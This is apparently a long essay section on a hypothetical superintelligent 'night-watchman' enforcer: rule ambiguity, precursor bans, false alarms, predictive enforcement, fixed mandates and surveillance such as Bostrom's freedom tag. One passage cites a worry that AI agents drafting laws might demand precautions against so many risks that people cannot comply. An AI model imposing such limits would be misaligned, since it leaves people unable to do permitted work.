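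The rulebook does settle the curveball, so it isn't an unsettled case in Hart's sense, but nobody wanted the answer the rulebook gave. A ban on invasions could also give answers nobody wants. Border patrols sometimes stray a few hundred metres into a neighbouring country while chasing smugglers, and governments mostly let it pass. An enforcer that followed the text might stop them all, while one that followed established practice would have to decide how many soldiers, and how many metres, governments tolerate. The league could try out its definitions in minor-league games, where a mistake did little harm, but the founders of a backstop enforcer could at best test theirs on the record of past conflicts.

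Wang and colleagues conclude that a system of enforcement is the rule, rather than an approximation of it. Hart discussed a similar idea using a game in which the scorer's rulings are final, and argued that a final ruling can still be wrong because the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule. The baseball trials seem to support him. Players complained that the 2019 zone judged curveballs badly, which would make little sense if a strike were whatever the machine called a strike. But the difference between a final ruling and a correct one might matter little to a laboratory that had no way to appeal.

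The league also limited how often the machine makes the call. Under the format it adopted for 2026, umpires call every pitch, and a team may have the machine check calls until it has lost two challenges. In the top minor league in 2024, teams challenged 3.9 calls a game, or roughly 1 percent of pitches. In the league's survey that year, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 percent preferred umpires alone, and 8 percent wanted the machine to call everything. Among fans, the figures were 47, 30 and 23 percent, in the same order.

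Most people in the survey thus preferred a system that leaves some mistakes uncorrected. One reason may be that people in baseball admire catchers who can make a doubtful pitch look like a strike, a skill that full automation would make useless. Their preference is weak evidence of how anyone would want a ban on bioweapons enforced. But a challenge system might suit the night watchman's rule against underhanded negotiating tactics. The enforcer would examine a threat only if the threatened government complained, and a limit on failed complaints would discourage frivolous ones. A challenge system wouldn't work for engineered viruses, because the victims would complain too late.

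### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two co-authors reported an experiment on a rule that seems even simpler, the speed limit. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, gave the same speeds and limits to 52 programmers working separately, and asked them to write software that would detect speeding and issue mock tickets. Some of the programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

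The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and gave another a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The specification reduced the differences between programs but didn't remove them.

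Much of the disagreement was about how to count offences. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays above the limit for ten minutes. One program treats this as a single offence and another as 600, so at $50 a ticket the driver owes either $50 or $30,000. Legislators never had to say which they meant, because a police officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading, and the question arose only with better detection. An enforcer that could see inside every flask would have to decide whether a team that grew a banned virus in 40 flasks had broken the ban once or 40 times. The car also went over the limit on hills when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit, and the law doesn't say whether that should count.

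These were students without legal training, and a legislature could settle the counting question in one sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lawmakers leave gaps than that they can't close them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). They argued that because programmers have to settle in advance how the law will treat every circumstance, officials who automate one stage of enforcement should preserve some human discretion, and even some inefficiency, at another. This argument applies better to fixed programs than to a superintelligence that could weigh the circumstances as they arose. Discretion can also hold back cautious people. It may save somebody who broke a rule for a good reason, but it doesn't help a laboratory head who won't start a study without knowing what the official will decide.

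### Directives for every case

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. A rule tells people in advance what they may do, but it fits some cases badly. A standard can fit every case, but people may learn what it required only when a court decides. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicts that technology will make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and software would turn it into a "microdirective", a simple command for each person in each situation. One example in the paper is a limit of 51.2 miles an hour for a driver with 12 years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

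Under this system, the head of the laboratory might learn before starting that the team may grow the strain for six rounds in the new cells and must then stop. Such a clear instruction would leave almost no reason for a safety margin. The system would also deal with much of Hart's first problem, because the software can answer each case when it arises and doesn't have to foresee it.

His second problem remains, because somebody still has to choose the goal. Suppose the vaccine study has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic that would kill two million people. On average, the study would cause two deaths and the vaccine would save five lives. The study should go ahead if the goal is to minimise deaths, but not if the goal is to minimise the chance of a man-made pandemic. Either could reasonably be the purpose of a ban on pandemic viruses, and we couldn't choose between them just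 by making better forecasts. The baseball league had to make the same kind of choice before it could tune its zone.

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) rejects the ideal of a perfect rule that yields one correct answer in every application. He argues that lawmakers can't foresee all the cases a rule will apply to or all the ways it will conflict with other rules, so the people who apply it must always rely on their own judgement. He traces the ideal back to Plato and Aristotle, who compared good laws to a craftsman's measuring tools. He also grants that automation is a matter of degree, and thinks it would be hard to object to a chip that keeps cars within the speed limit.

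His argument about foresight works well against commands written in advance, but less well against commands issued on the spot. His point about conflicting rules holds against both. Vietnam could have received a microdirective in 1978 on whether to invade Cambodia, but only if somebody had already ranked the night watchman's duty to stop invasions against its duty to prevent genocide.

Günther also worries that each person would see only their own commands. If one laboratory may grow a strain for six rounds and its neighbour for nine, neither can tell whether the difference reflects their equipment or favouritism, and they can't easily protest together. Schneier and Penney (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, would allow personalised enforcement only where it is unlikely to frighten people out of lawful conduct, as in routine administration. A ban on pandemic viruses backed by an irresistible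 enforcer does not meet that condition.

### Predicting what a panel would decide

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests leaving ambiguities to a body like a court, whose members might be people, AI systems or people with AI help. It also suggests two ways the enforcer could resolve them itself. It could simulate a named panel of people and adopt whatever they would agree on, or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power.

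Simulating a panel replaces a question about what a rule means with a question of fact. Whether a disease is "serious" may have no answer, but there might well be an answer to what nine particular people would say about it after a week of discussion, and a more capable enforcer would predict that answer more reliably. Greater accuracy is therefore useful even in cases the rule does not settle.

The outcome of a real discussion depends partly on chance. If each of nine members independently has a 60 percent chance of calling the disease serious, the majority will call it serious about 73 percent of the time. In the other 27 percent, the same people with the same evidence will reach the opposite verdict. The enforcer could simulate 1,000 discussions and adopt the most common verdict, which would nearly always be the same. The founders would still have to decide how the simulation works, including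 whether the panel hears from the laboratory and whether members chosen in 2030 learn the biology of 2060. These choices could change the verdict.

A simulated panel also gives no reasons unless the enforcer publishes them. Günther thinks citizens have a right to ask lawmakers for a public justification of their laws. Published reasons would also help other laboratories infer how the panel would treat their own work. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues more generally that open standards have fewer drawbacks as computers get better at predicting how the law will apply. If the head of the laboratory could predict the panel as well as the enforcer does, a vague ban would hardly be a deterrent.

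The bargain between powers is less attractive. A rich country with spare hospital beds might accept the risk of a mild new virus in return for a better vaccine, while a poor country might not, and a bargain weighted by power would favour the rich one. One commenter on the post also pointed out that powerful actors have rarely deferred to the impartial judges available to them. It isn't obvious that they would defer to simulated ones.

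### Asking first

A simpler remedy is to let people ask the enforcer before they act. For a fee, the US tax agency already issues private letter rulings on how the law applies to a planned transaction. The taxpayer can generally rely on the ruling if they described the plan correctly, but other taxpayers can't. The agency also publishes a list of subjects on which it won't rule.

An enforcer that answered immediately and for free would remove most of the doubt about what is allowed in ordinary cases. Research is harder because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will produce. A laboratory head might ask in January about a strain that can't spread between people and receive permission. If a variant that can spread appears in May, it will already be in the freezer by the time the head asks again. The January answer would be useful only if it covered surprises, for example by promising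 that a team that stops, reports the result and hands over the sample will lose nothing else.

Accurate refusals can also reveal dangerous knowledge. Suppose somebody who wants to build a weapon asks about 100 possible changes to a virus, and the enforcer forbids four. They then know which four would probably work. The enforcer could hide those four by also refusing 36 harmless changes, so that only one refusal in ten pointed to a dangerous one, but honest researchers would lose the 36. The leak would matter only if the enforcer could fail to stop an attempt, or if the major powers later retired it, which the night-watchman proposal allows. So the enforcer may have good reason to be vague in the field where researchers most need clear answers.

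### What perfect detection leaves

The safety-margin formula gives a rough estimate of how much shadow remains, because it covers doubt about where the line is as well as measurement error. Suppose a laboratory expects the line to be at 10 units of care, with a standard deviation of 1, and the enforcer's measurements have a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is about 2.24, and with a penalty of 20 the laboratory keeps a margin of 3.57. If the measurements become perfect, the margin falls to 2.04. This remaining margin, more than half the original, comes from doubt about where the line is, so better measurement can't reduce it.

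Perfect detection does have one indirect advantage, which is that it makes an enforcer's inaction easier to interpret. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that when a state leaves a clear rule unenforced, people learn that the state is weak and start to break the rule. When it leaves a vague standard unenforced, they can't be sure what the inaction means and may go on complying. If everyone knows that an enforcer sees everything and can stop anything, its inaction can only mean that the conduct is allowed. Each time it lets a doubtful act pass, people who hear about it learn that similar acts are allowed.

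But somebody has to be the first to test an unsettled case. Imagine 20 laboratories that would each gain 30 from the same doubtful method. There is an even chance that the enforcer will treat the method as forbidden, in which case the first laboratory to try it would lose 100. That laboratory can expect to lose 35 on average, so none of them tries, although the group as a whole could expect to gain 250 if one did. If the first laboratory would lose only 20 when stopped, it could expect to gain 5, and one of them would probably go ahead. A gentle response therefore matters even if the enforcer never makes a factual mistake, because it makes people more willing to test unsettled cases.

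The founders could also choose a default for cases the rule does not settle. Criminal courts in many countries resolve real doubts about the meaning of a law in favour of the accused, and an enforcer could hold back in the same way whenever its rule did not settle a case. Few people would want that default for pandemic viruses. If 50 of the 10,000 experiments in the earlier example were in real doubt each year, stopping them all would end half a percent of the research, and most people would probably accept that. Those 50 experiments would then be forbidden, so they would no longer belong to the enforcer's shadow.

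## Whether accuracy narrows or widens what is forbidden

Stopping all 50 doubtful experiments would remove the doubt by widening the ban. So far, in the sum R = P − M + S, the conduct that the rule permits (P) has stayed fixed as the enforcer improves. But rule-makers know roughly how well a rule can be enforced, and they may forbid more or less as a result. Such a change can easily outweigh the effect of accuracy on safety margins. The cautious laboratory in the earlier example kept 84 of its 100 projects under a middling enforcer and would keep 95 under a flawless one. If the flawless enforcer came with a ban on 20 projects instead of 5, the laboratory would keep only 80.

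### Banning the steps that lead to harm

A precursor rule bans an act that is harmless in itself because it may lead to a harmful one. Since 2006, for example, US law has limited how much of certain cold medicines a person may buy in a day, because criminals can turn the decongestant in them into methamphetamine. The law restricts all buyers, most of whom just have a cold, because counting boxes at a pharmacy is much easier than finding a home drug laboratory.

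Economists treat this as a choice between penalizing a dangerous act and penalizing the harm that sometimes follows. With the chemical tank from the earlier example, the state can charge the owner $1 million for using it, or wait for a spill, which has a 10 percent chance of happening, and charge for the $10 million of damage. Either way the owner expects to lose $1 million. But suppose the owner has only $2 million and saves $300,000 by using the substandard tank. A charge after a spill can take at most $2 million, so the owner expects to lose only $200,000 and uses the tank. A certain charge of $1 million for using the tank would prevent this.

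Polinsky and Shavell add that people who dislike risk are better off with the smaller, more certain charge. Some acts are also easier to check than their results. For example, checking whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks is easier than finding out which ship leaked. In other cases the harm is easier to sanction. Police catch drivers who crash more readily than drivers who only speed, and measuring damage is often simpler than estimating how dangerous an act was.

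Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that, in a simple model, punishing the act deters as well as punishing the harm but means punishing more people. If 1,000 owners used such tanks anyway, the state would charge all of them under a rule against the tanks, but only about 100 under a rule against spills. For an experiment with a one in a thousand chance of starting a pandemic, punishing the act would mean punishing about 1,000 teams for every team that caused one.

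Rules also tend to cover what inspectors can verify. A factory's pollution depends on whether it has a scrubber, a device that cleans its exhaust, and on how well the staff maintain it. Polinsky and Shavell note that a regulator who can see the scrubber but not the maintenance may have to regulate only the scrubber. Similarly, regulators limit truck drivers' hours as a proxy for limiting tiredness.

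Where sanctions work badly, the law can prevent the act instead. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a town that fences its reservoir because it can't easily catch polluters. The fence also keeps out people who would never have polluted the water.

Poor information doesn't always lead to broad rules, however. Shavell argues that a state that knows little about what people will do should generally intervene later. If it can't tell which gun carriers will threaten somebody, it may do best to allow carrying and punish those who brandish their guns. This advice holds only if punishment deters people and society can bear the harm done in the meantime. Neither is true of engineered pandemics, so an enforcer that can't tell dangerous work from safe work may have to ban both.

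In Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might respond by closing physics departments, seizing glass and batteries, and executing people on the spot for possessing them. An enforcer that could see someone start to assemble a bomb, and could get there in time to stop them, would need to ban only the assembly.

### How better evidence can shrink a ban

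Suppose a catastrophe would cost H, and stopping an activity costs c. The enforcer should stop the activity if the chance p that it will cause the catastrophe satisfies pH > c, or

p > c/H.

In the earlier example, a pandemic that killed a million people cost $10 trillion. If closing a laboratory costs $10 million, the threshold is one in a million.

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories look alike from outside and that one of them will cause the pandemic unless the enforcer stops it. Without a test, each laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of being the dangerous one. That is 1,000 times the threshold, so the enforcer closes them all, which amounts to banning the whole field.

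A test would help if the laboratories that passed it were unlikely enough to be dangerous. If the test misses a dangerous laboratory with probability m, a laboratory that passes has roughly an m/1,000 chance of being dangerous. The table assumes that the test also wrongly flags 1 percent of safe laboratories.

| Test | Chance that a laboratory which passes is dangerous | Laboratories closed |
|---|---|---|
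| None | 1 in 1,000 (no laboratory is tested) | 1,000 |
| Misses 1 dangerous laboratory in 1,000 | just over 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| Misses 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 11 |

The test in the middle row catches 99.9 percent of dangerous laboratories, but the risk from each laboratory that passes is still almost exactly at the threshold, so the enforcer closes them all. A test that catches 99.99 percent frees 989 of them. False negatives keep safe laboratories closed here because the enforcer can't be sure enough that a laboratory that passes is safe, whereas in the models of fines and safety margins lawful people suffered mainly from false positives. The sudden jump comes from the fixed threshold. An enforcer with a slightly higher threshold would have freed the 989 with the weaker test.

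Officials sometimes give up a precursor rule when better detection can replace it, as some airports have done with liquids. In 2006 British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Airports soon limited liquids in hand luggage to containers of 100 millilitres, because their scanners couldn't reliably distinguish a bomb from a bottle of water. Newer scanners are much better at this, and in July 2025 Edinburgh and Birmingham airports began to allow containers of up to two litres. But the change took 19 years at those two airports, and in 2024 the British government reimposed the limit on several airports that had already dropped it.

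Better evidence also has to arrive early enough to be useful. Bostrom asks how long a dangerous technology takes to use, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from innocent behaviour. If the first unmistakable step comes an hour before a virus is ready for release, and the enforcer needs six hours to reach the building, it has to act while the work still looks innocent. Greater accuracy wouldn't change that, so the enforcer would have to become faster or some rule against precursors would have to stay.

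### Many false alarms and few plots

The laboratories in the example were an unusually risky group. Most people will never plan a catastrophe, so even a very accurate enforcer that watched everybody would mostly accuse innocent people. Suppose 100 plots a year arise among 8 billion people, and the enforcer detects them all but also raises one false alarm per million people a year. It will raise 8,000 false alarms a year, and about 99 percent of its interventions will be mistaken. False alarms would equal true ones only if the rate fell to one per 80 million people a year.

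How much lawful conduct people give up depends on their own chance of being falsely accused, not on the share of accusations that are wrong. A risk of one in a million a year comes to about one in 12,500 over an 80-year life, which few people would worry about. Across 8 billion people, it also means 8,000 false alarms a year, and these would not fall evenly. If all of them fell on 100,000 people who work with dangerous microbes, each would face an 8 percent chance every year, and many would find other work.

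Volume creates the same problem in current policing. Flock Safety, an American company, runs cameras that read number plates and send alerts to the police. According to the magazine The Flaw, its system scans 20 billion vehicles a month. If one scan in ten million led to a wrong alert, it would produce 2,000 wrong alerts a month. The magazine describes the mistaken arrest of a man named Upchurch, who settled with the officer for $35,000.

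Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong support for imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, could not be deterred. At 100 to one, imprisoning all of them would also mean imprisoning more than 800,000 innocent people.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the enforcer does after an alarm. If each of the 8,000 false alarms led to a year in prison, innocent people would lose 8,000 years. If each led to a half-hour phone call, they would lose 4,000 hours in total, or less than half a year. Bostrom's proposals include milder measures, such as asking a suspect to explain, or barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment instead of locking them up. A call also warns a real plotter, so it is safe only if the enforcer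 can still stop someone who knows it is watching.

Gentler interventions also lower the threshold c/H. Suppose that an inspection costs a laboratory $100,000 and would catch whatever the test had missed. The threshold for an inspection is then one in 100 million. The 989 laboratories that passed the better test each have a risk of about one in 10 million, which is above the threshold, so all of them are worth inspecting. The ten laboratories that the test wrongly flagged already lose about $100 million together from closure, and the inspections cost the others another $99 million. The total cost to lawful laboratories nearly doubles, although no laboratory is worse off by more than $100,000.

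A flagged laboratory is much harder to clear. One of the 11 flagged laboratories is dangerous, so each has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. Under the original threshold, a follow-up inspection could clear a flagged laboratory only if it missed fewer than about one in 100,000 dangerous laboratories. The alternative is to keep the laboratory open with an inspector inside, which is still less restrictive than closing it.

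If people have to check the alarms, their time limits enforcement. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows that a partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence, and that the false positive rate then matters as much as the amount of detection. Suppose reviewers can check 2,000 alarms a year. If the old system flags 60 of the 100 plots and raises 1,940 false alarms, they can check every alarm and reach all 60 plots. If a new system flags all 100 plots but raises 8,000 false alarms, reviewers who check alarms in no particular order will reach only about 25 plots.

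### Acting on forecasts

The 1,000 laboratories started above the threshold, so a better test could only release them. But when a group's average risk is below the threshold, better forecasting can lead the enforcer to restrict some of its members. Suppose there are a million biology students whose chance of someday starting a pandemic averages one in ten million, and the enforcer acts against anyone whose chance exceeds one in a million. The table shows what happens if it learns to identify the students who account for 80 percent of the total risk.

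| Forecasting | Students above the threshold | Average risk of each |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell students apart | 0 | — |
| Narrows the risk to 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Narrows the risk to 20 | 20 | 1 in 250 |

When accuracy improves from the first row to the second, the enforcer acts against 20,000 students it used to leave alone, though there is only about an 8 percent chance that any of them would have started a pandemic. Forecasting has to become about 1,000 times more precise before the number of students it acts against falls to 20. Whether accuracy narrows or widens the enforcer's reach depends on whether a group's average risk is above or below the threshold. An enforcer that cannot tell a group's members apart acts against all of them if the average is above the threshold and none of them if it is below, and most people are in groups below it.

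Better forecasting, like better detection, can also let the enforcer wait longer before it stops a banned project. The same skill lets it act years before anyone has done anything, and accuracy doesn't determine which the enforcer does.

Shavell gives a reason to expect earlier action. He argues for waiting when the state knows less than the people it governs, but says the argument reverses when the state knows more. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, threatening the users with penalties achieves little, so officials may prefer to ban it. He adds that the state could instead tell people about the danger, and would then have no such reason to step in early. A superintelligence could easily warn people about insecticides, or about a chemical that reacts badly in storage. Warning them about engineered viruses is much harder, because explaining why an experiment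 is dangerous may also teach somebody how to make a weapon.

AI systems in 2026 are useful forecasters but nowhere near this level. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experienced human forecasters still beat the best language model on ForecastBench, its continuing test. The humans had a Brier score, which measures the squared error in stated probabilities, of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the model. Answering "50 percent" every time would score 0.25. The institute expected models to catch up around late 2026 if the trend continued, so they may already have done so. But the test mostly asks about subjects with long records to learn from, such as economic figures, prices and political events.

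Forecasting individual lives is harder. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would fare, using 15 years of detailed data on more than 4,000 families. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Stronger AI would probably do somewhat better, but it couldn't extract the reasons for people's choices from data that don't contain them. An enforcer that watched everyone would have far more data, but it would have to collect them from millions of people who were never going to do anything wrong.

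The enforcer's warnings also make its accuracy hard to check, because they change what people do. If it warns Russia not to invade and Russia doesn't, nobody can tell whether Russia would have invaded. An enforcer that prevented 100 invasions with warnings would have the same record as one that wrongly predicted 100. For minor duties, such as not using underhanded negotiating tactics, the founders could have the enforcer ignore a random tenth of its forecasts and see whether they came true. They couldn't do that with pandemics, but they could have it watch suspects longer before stepping in and count how many gave up on their own.

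Forecasts can also seem to confirm themselves. Chicago's police once listed the people they thought most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the research institute RAND found in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people off it, but that the police were more likely to arrest them for shootings. The arrests might have looked like evidence that the list was right, but they may only have reflected closer police attention to the people on it.

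Violators will try to avoid whatever triggers the forecast. In the model by Jin and colleagues, firms can respond to monitoring by redesigning what they do, and if AI makes redesign cheaper, the regulator needs to do more to deter them. A bomb-maker could learn which purchases draw attention and stop making them. Innocent people, who have no reason to study the system, would keep making those purchases and attract a growing share of the suspicion.

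### When enforcement costs almost nothing

Enforcement can spread without forecasts if violations become cheaper to find. Suppose a rule against leaving rubbish bins on the pavement would prevent $2 of nuisance per violation, but finding each violation costs $40 of an officer's time. No sensible town would enforce the rule, and most wouldn't pass it. If software could find each violation for ten cents, a town might pass and enforce it. Enforcing old rules reduces S and passing new ones reduces P, so cheap enforcement can shrink people's room to act in both ways.

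Shavell pointed out that society could put a police officer in every car to prevent bad turns and speeding, but that this would be "absurdly expensive", so it fines bad drivers instead. Software has since made a weaker form of prevention cheap. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to carry a system that works out the speed limit and alerts drivers who exceed it, though they can override it or switch it off.

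Bankston and Soltani argue in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that the expense of surveillance used to protect people's privacy, and that courts should take account of this. They start from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a man's car by satellite for 28 days. Five Supreme Court justices thought that such long tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they didn't give a clear rule for other cases. In a summary of the essay, Soltani proposes a test that a new technique fails if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. If following a car costs $100 an hour, 28 days of it costs about $67,000, so a tracker that cost less than about $6,700 would fail. A $200 tracker would cost less than a thirtieth of that limit.

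A backstop enforcer would fail this test by an enormous margin, since the point of having one is to watch the world cheaply. A flawless enforcer would fail just as badly as an error-prone one, because the test does not depend on accuracy. Under American law, failing would not make the surveillance illegal, but the police would usually need a warrant. That is a reasonable model for the enforcer, which could need outside permission to look closely at someone even if looking cost nothing.

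A system that watched everyone for signs of a virus attack would also detect much else, as a police officer parked by the road does. Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, calls this kind of enforcement effort general. Governments would be tempted to use the system against theft and tax evasion too, which Bostrom counts as a benefit. He estimates that if monitoring cost about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its output and would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, and finance ministers who had to find the money would have a strong reason to widen the system's use.

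An article on the legal website Lawfare reports that AI surveillance and policing have become increasingly common in American cities, and warns that such systems seem to help authoritarian governments suppress unrest and stay in power. The Center for Humane Technology (2026) puts the number of AI systems in use by law enforcement at 238, correcting the figure of nearly 200 given in one of its podcasts. Detection is spreading, but neither source shows that legislators are forbidding more because of it.

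Drink-driving laws are better evidence of that. Before police could measure alcohol easily, they had to show that a driver was drunk. Chemical tests allowed lawmakers to adopt a precursor rule, which forbids driving above a set level of alcohol in the blood whether or not the driver is impaired. In 1939 Indiana set a level of 0.15 percent as evidence of drunkenness. By 2005 every US state had made it an offence to drive at 0.08 percent, and Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05. Better measurement didn't lead lawmakers to forbid less in this case, although campaigners and research on crashes also influenced them. The wider ban wasn't necessarily worse, since the lower limits probably saved many lives.

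Human officials detect only some violations because their time and attention are limited. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) suggests that AI agents could discover and penalise even the most minor ones, and that governments might let them decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write laws, and warns that they might demand precautions against so many risks that people couldn't comply. For example, an AI that can easily foresee 10,000 ways to start a fire may not recognise that a cook can't foresee them all.

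### What a fixed mandate changes

Barring the enforcer from extending its list of prohibitions would block the most direct way for that list to grow. However easy it became to police rubbish bins, nobody could add them to the night watchman's duties without the consent of all the major powers. The difficulty of amending the list makes mistakes hard to correct, but here it would protect people.

But if the mandate names an outcome instead of an act, it can forbid more without any change to its text. Suppose the enforcer must prevent wars and blocks anything that raises the chance of war by more than one in a million. A mediocre forecaster cannot tell how a new tariff affects that chance, so it ignores tariffs. A better one finds that a particular tariff raises the chance from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, which is 1,000 times the threshold, so the enforcer blocks it. As its forecasts improve,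 it will find similar effects in elections, news reports and football matches, and its duty to prevent wars will come to cover most of politics.

A ban on sending troops across a border doesn't widen as the enforcer becomes more accurate, because a tariff is not an invasion however accurately anyone traces its effects. The founders could therefore write a mandate that lists forbidden acts, and let the enforcer intervene only when somebody has begun one or is about to. People would sometimes die as a result, since an enforcer that ignored distant causes would have to stop some wars at the border that it could have prevented years earlier by blocking a tariff. That seems worth accepting for a system that nobody can resist. The founders would also have to fix the threshold and the means of intervention, because otherwise gentler means would justify acting on ever weaker suspicions.

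The number of interventions could also be limited. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. A cap of 1,000 interventions a year would force an enforcer with 8,100 alarms to act only on the strongest, which suits a duty like preventing underhanded negotiating tactics. The same cap would be reckless for preventing pandemics, because an enforcer that had used up its quota by October would have to ignore a plot in November. For that duty, reaching the cap could trigger an outside review of the enforcer's methods instead of stopping its work.

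Governments would still ask the enforcer for help with other things. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. An enforcer built this way would treat its mandate as law and refuse a minister who wanted to use its records to find tax evaders. They also expect that the state would need to watch AI agents and their owners less if the agents reliably obeyed the law. But if the powers amended the mandate to allow this use of the records, the enforcer would comply.

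A fixed mandate also keeps what is forbidden from narrowing. If the founders start with a moderately accurate enforcer, they may sensibly ban all work on live respiratory viruses outside a few licensed sites, much as the enforcer in the example closed all 1,000 laboratories. Once the enforcer's test improves, this precursor rule will be unnecessary, but every major power will have to agree to remove it. The founders could avoid this by writing the rule to lapse once the test misses fewer than one dangerous laboratory in 10,000, while the ban on making pandemic viruses stays.

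Somebody other than the enforcer would have to confirm that the test was that good. Real violations are too rare to measure the miss rate, so the examiners would need decoys, harmless projects made to look dangerous. As with false positives, confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the examiners could run only 300 decoys, they could confirm only that the miss rate was below about one in 100, and the 1,000 laboratories would stay closed.

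## Surveillance and unused power under an enforcer that makes no mistakes

Suppose an enforcer catches every violation, never condemns a lawful act and never wrongly predicts that someone will attempt a violation, and everyone believes this. The head of the virus laboratory no longer has to fear a false accusation, so the vaccine study can go ahead. But the enforcer still watches the laboratory and has the power to close it. Either the surveillance or the power might lead people to give up things that no rule forbids.

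### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking. In it, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs work out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, they pass the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

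The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. Arrests follow only if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. The figure of about $140 per person a year is an assumption about how far costs might fall.

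The software's accuracy determines how much of this anyone sees. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once a month and an officer needed five minutes to clear each alarm, eight billion wearers would cause about 267 million false alarms a day, enough to occupy 2.8 million officers working eight-hour shifts. At one false alarm per million people a year, officers would look in on about 22 innocent people a day worldwide, and with flawless software they would see only violators.

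The tags would still record everyone else. Bostrom worries that people who think everything they do is on the record may become guarded and "blandly conventional". He adds that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority pursue people who are now protected by anonymity. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, and the tags collect far more than that requires. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap to build, and that stopping it could take extreme and novel forms of surveillance.

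Some evidence suggests that people avoid lawful activities when they think they may be watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American surveillance. Some readers may have feared that an analyst would mistake their curiosity for a plot, a mistake a flawless enforcer would never make. The study therefore can't show how many would still have avoided the articles if they had known the observer was accurate.

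People would still have a reason to be careful, because recordings can be misused later even if whoever made them behaved well. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that somebody would steal the archive or turn it to another purpose, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39 percent. A student who went to a meeting of an unpopular but legal party at 20 would have to worry about the recording until 70. If the system deleted everything after a week, a breach would expose a week of each person's life instead of 50 years.

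### Sensing, storing and revealing

An enforcer that must catch every violation has to sense a great deal, but it could store much less and reveal almost nothing. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog smells everything in a suitcase, keeps no record of the contents and signals only whether it has found explosives. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog to illustrate an arrangement in which particular people learn particular facts and can use them only for agreed purposes.

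Surveillance can involve very different amounts of information. A freedom tag that recorded one megabit per second would produce about four terabytes a year. A daily yes-or-no answer to the question "is this person making a pandemic virus?" would take up 365 bits a year, which fits in a single text message.

Trask and colleagues identify three problems that usually prevent people from sharing only the answer to a question. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it as they like. Information also tends to come in bundles, so a customer who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. A trusted overseer can reduce both problems but might also misuse what they see. Bostrom's system has this third problem, since the watchers who check the freedom officers need watching too.

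Yes-or-no answers can also do harm. Thirty-three of them are enough to identify one person among eight billion, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. An operator free to choose the questions could soon find out almost anything. So somebody other than the operator must control which questions the system may ask, which Trask and colleagues call flow governance.

They also list four other requirements. Whoever processes the information shouldn't be able to read it, and whoever receives the answer shouldn't be able to work out the rest of the information from it. The recipient needs to know that the information came from the right source and that the system processed it as agreed.

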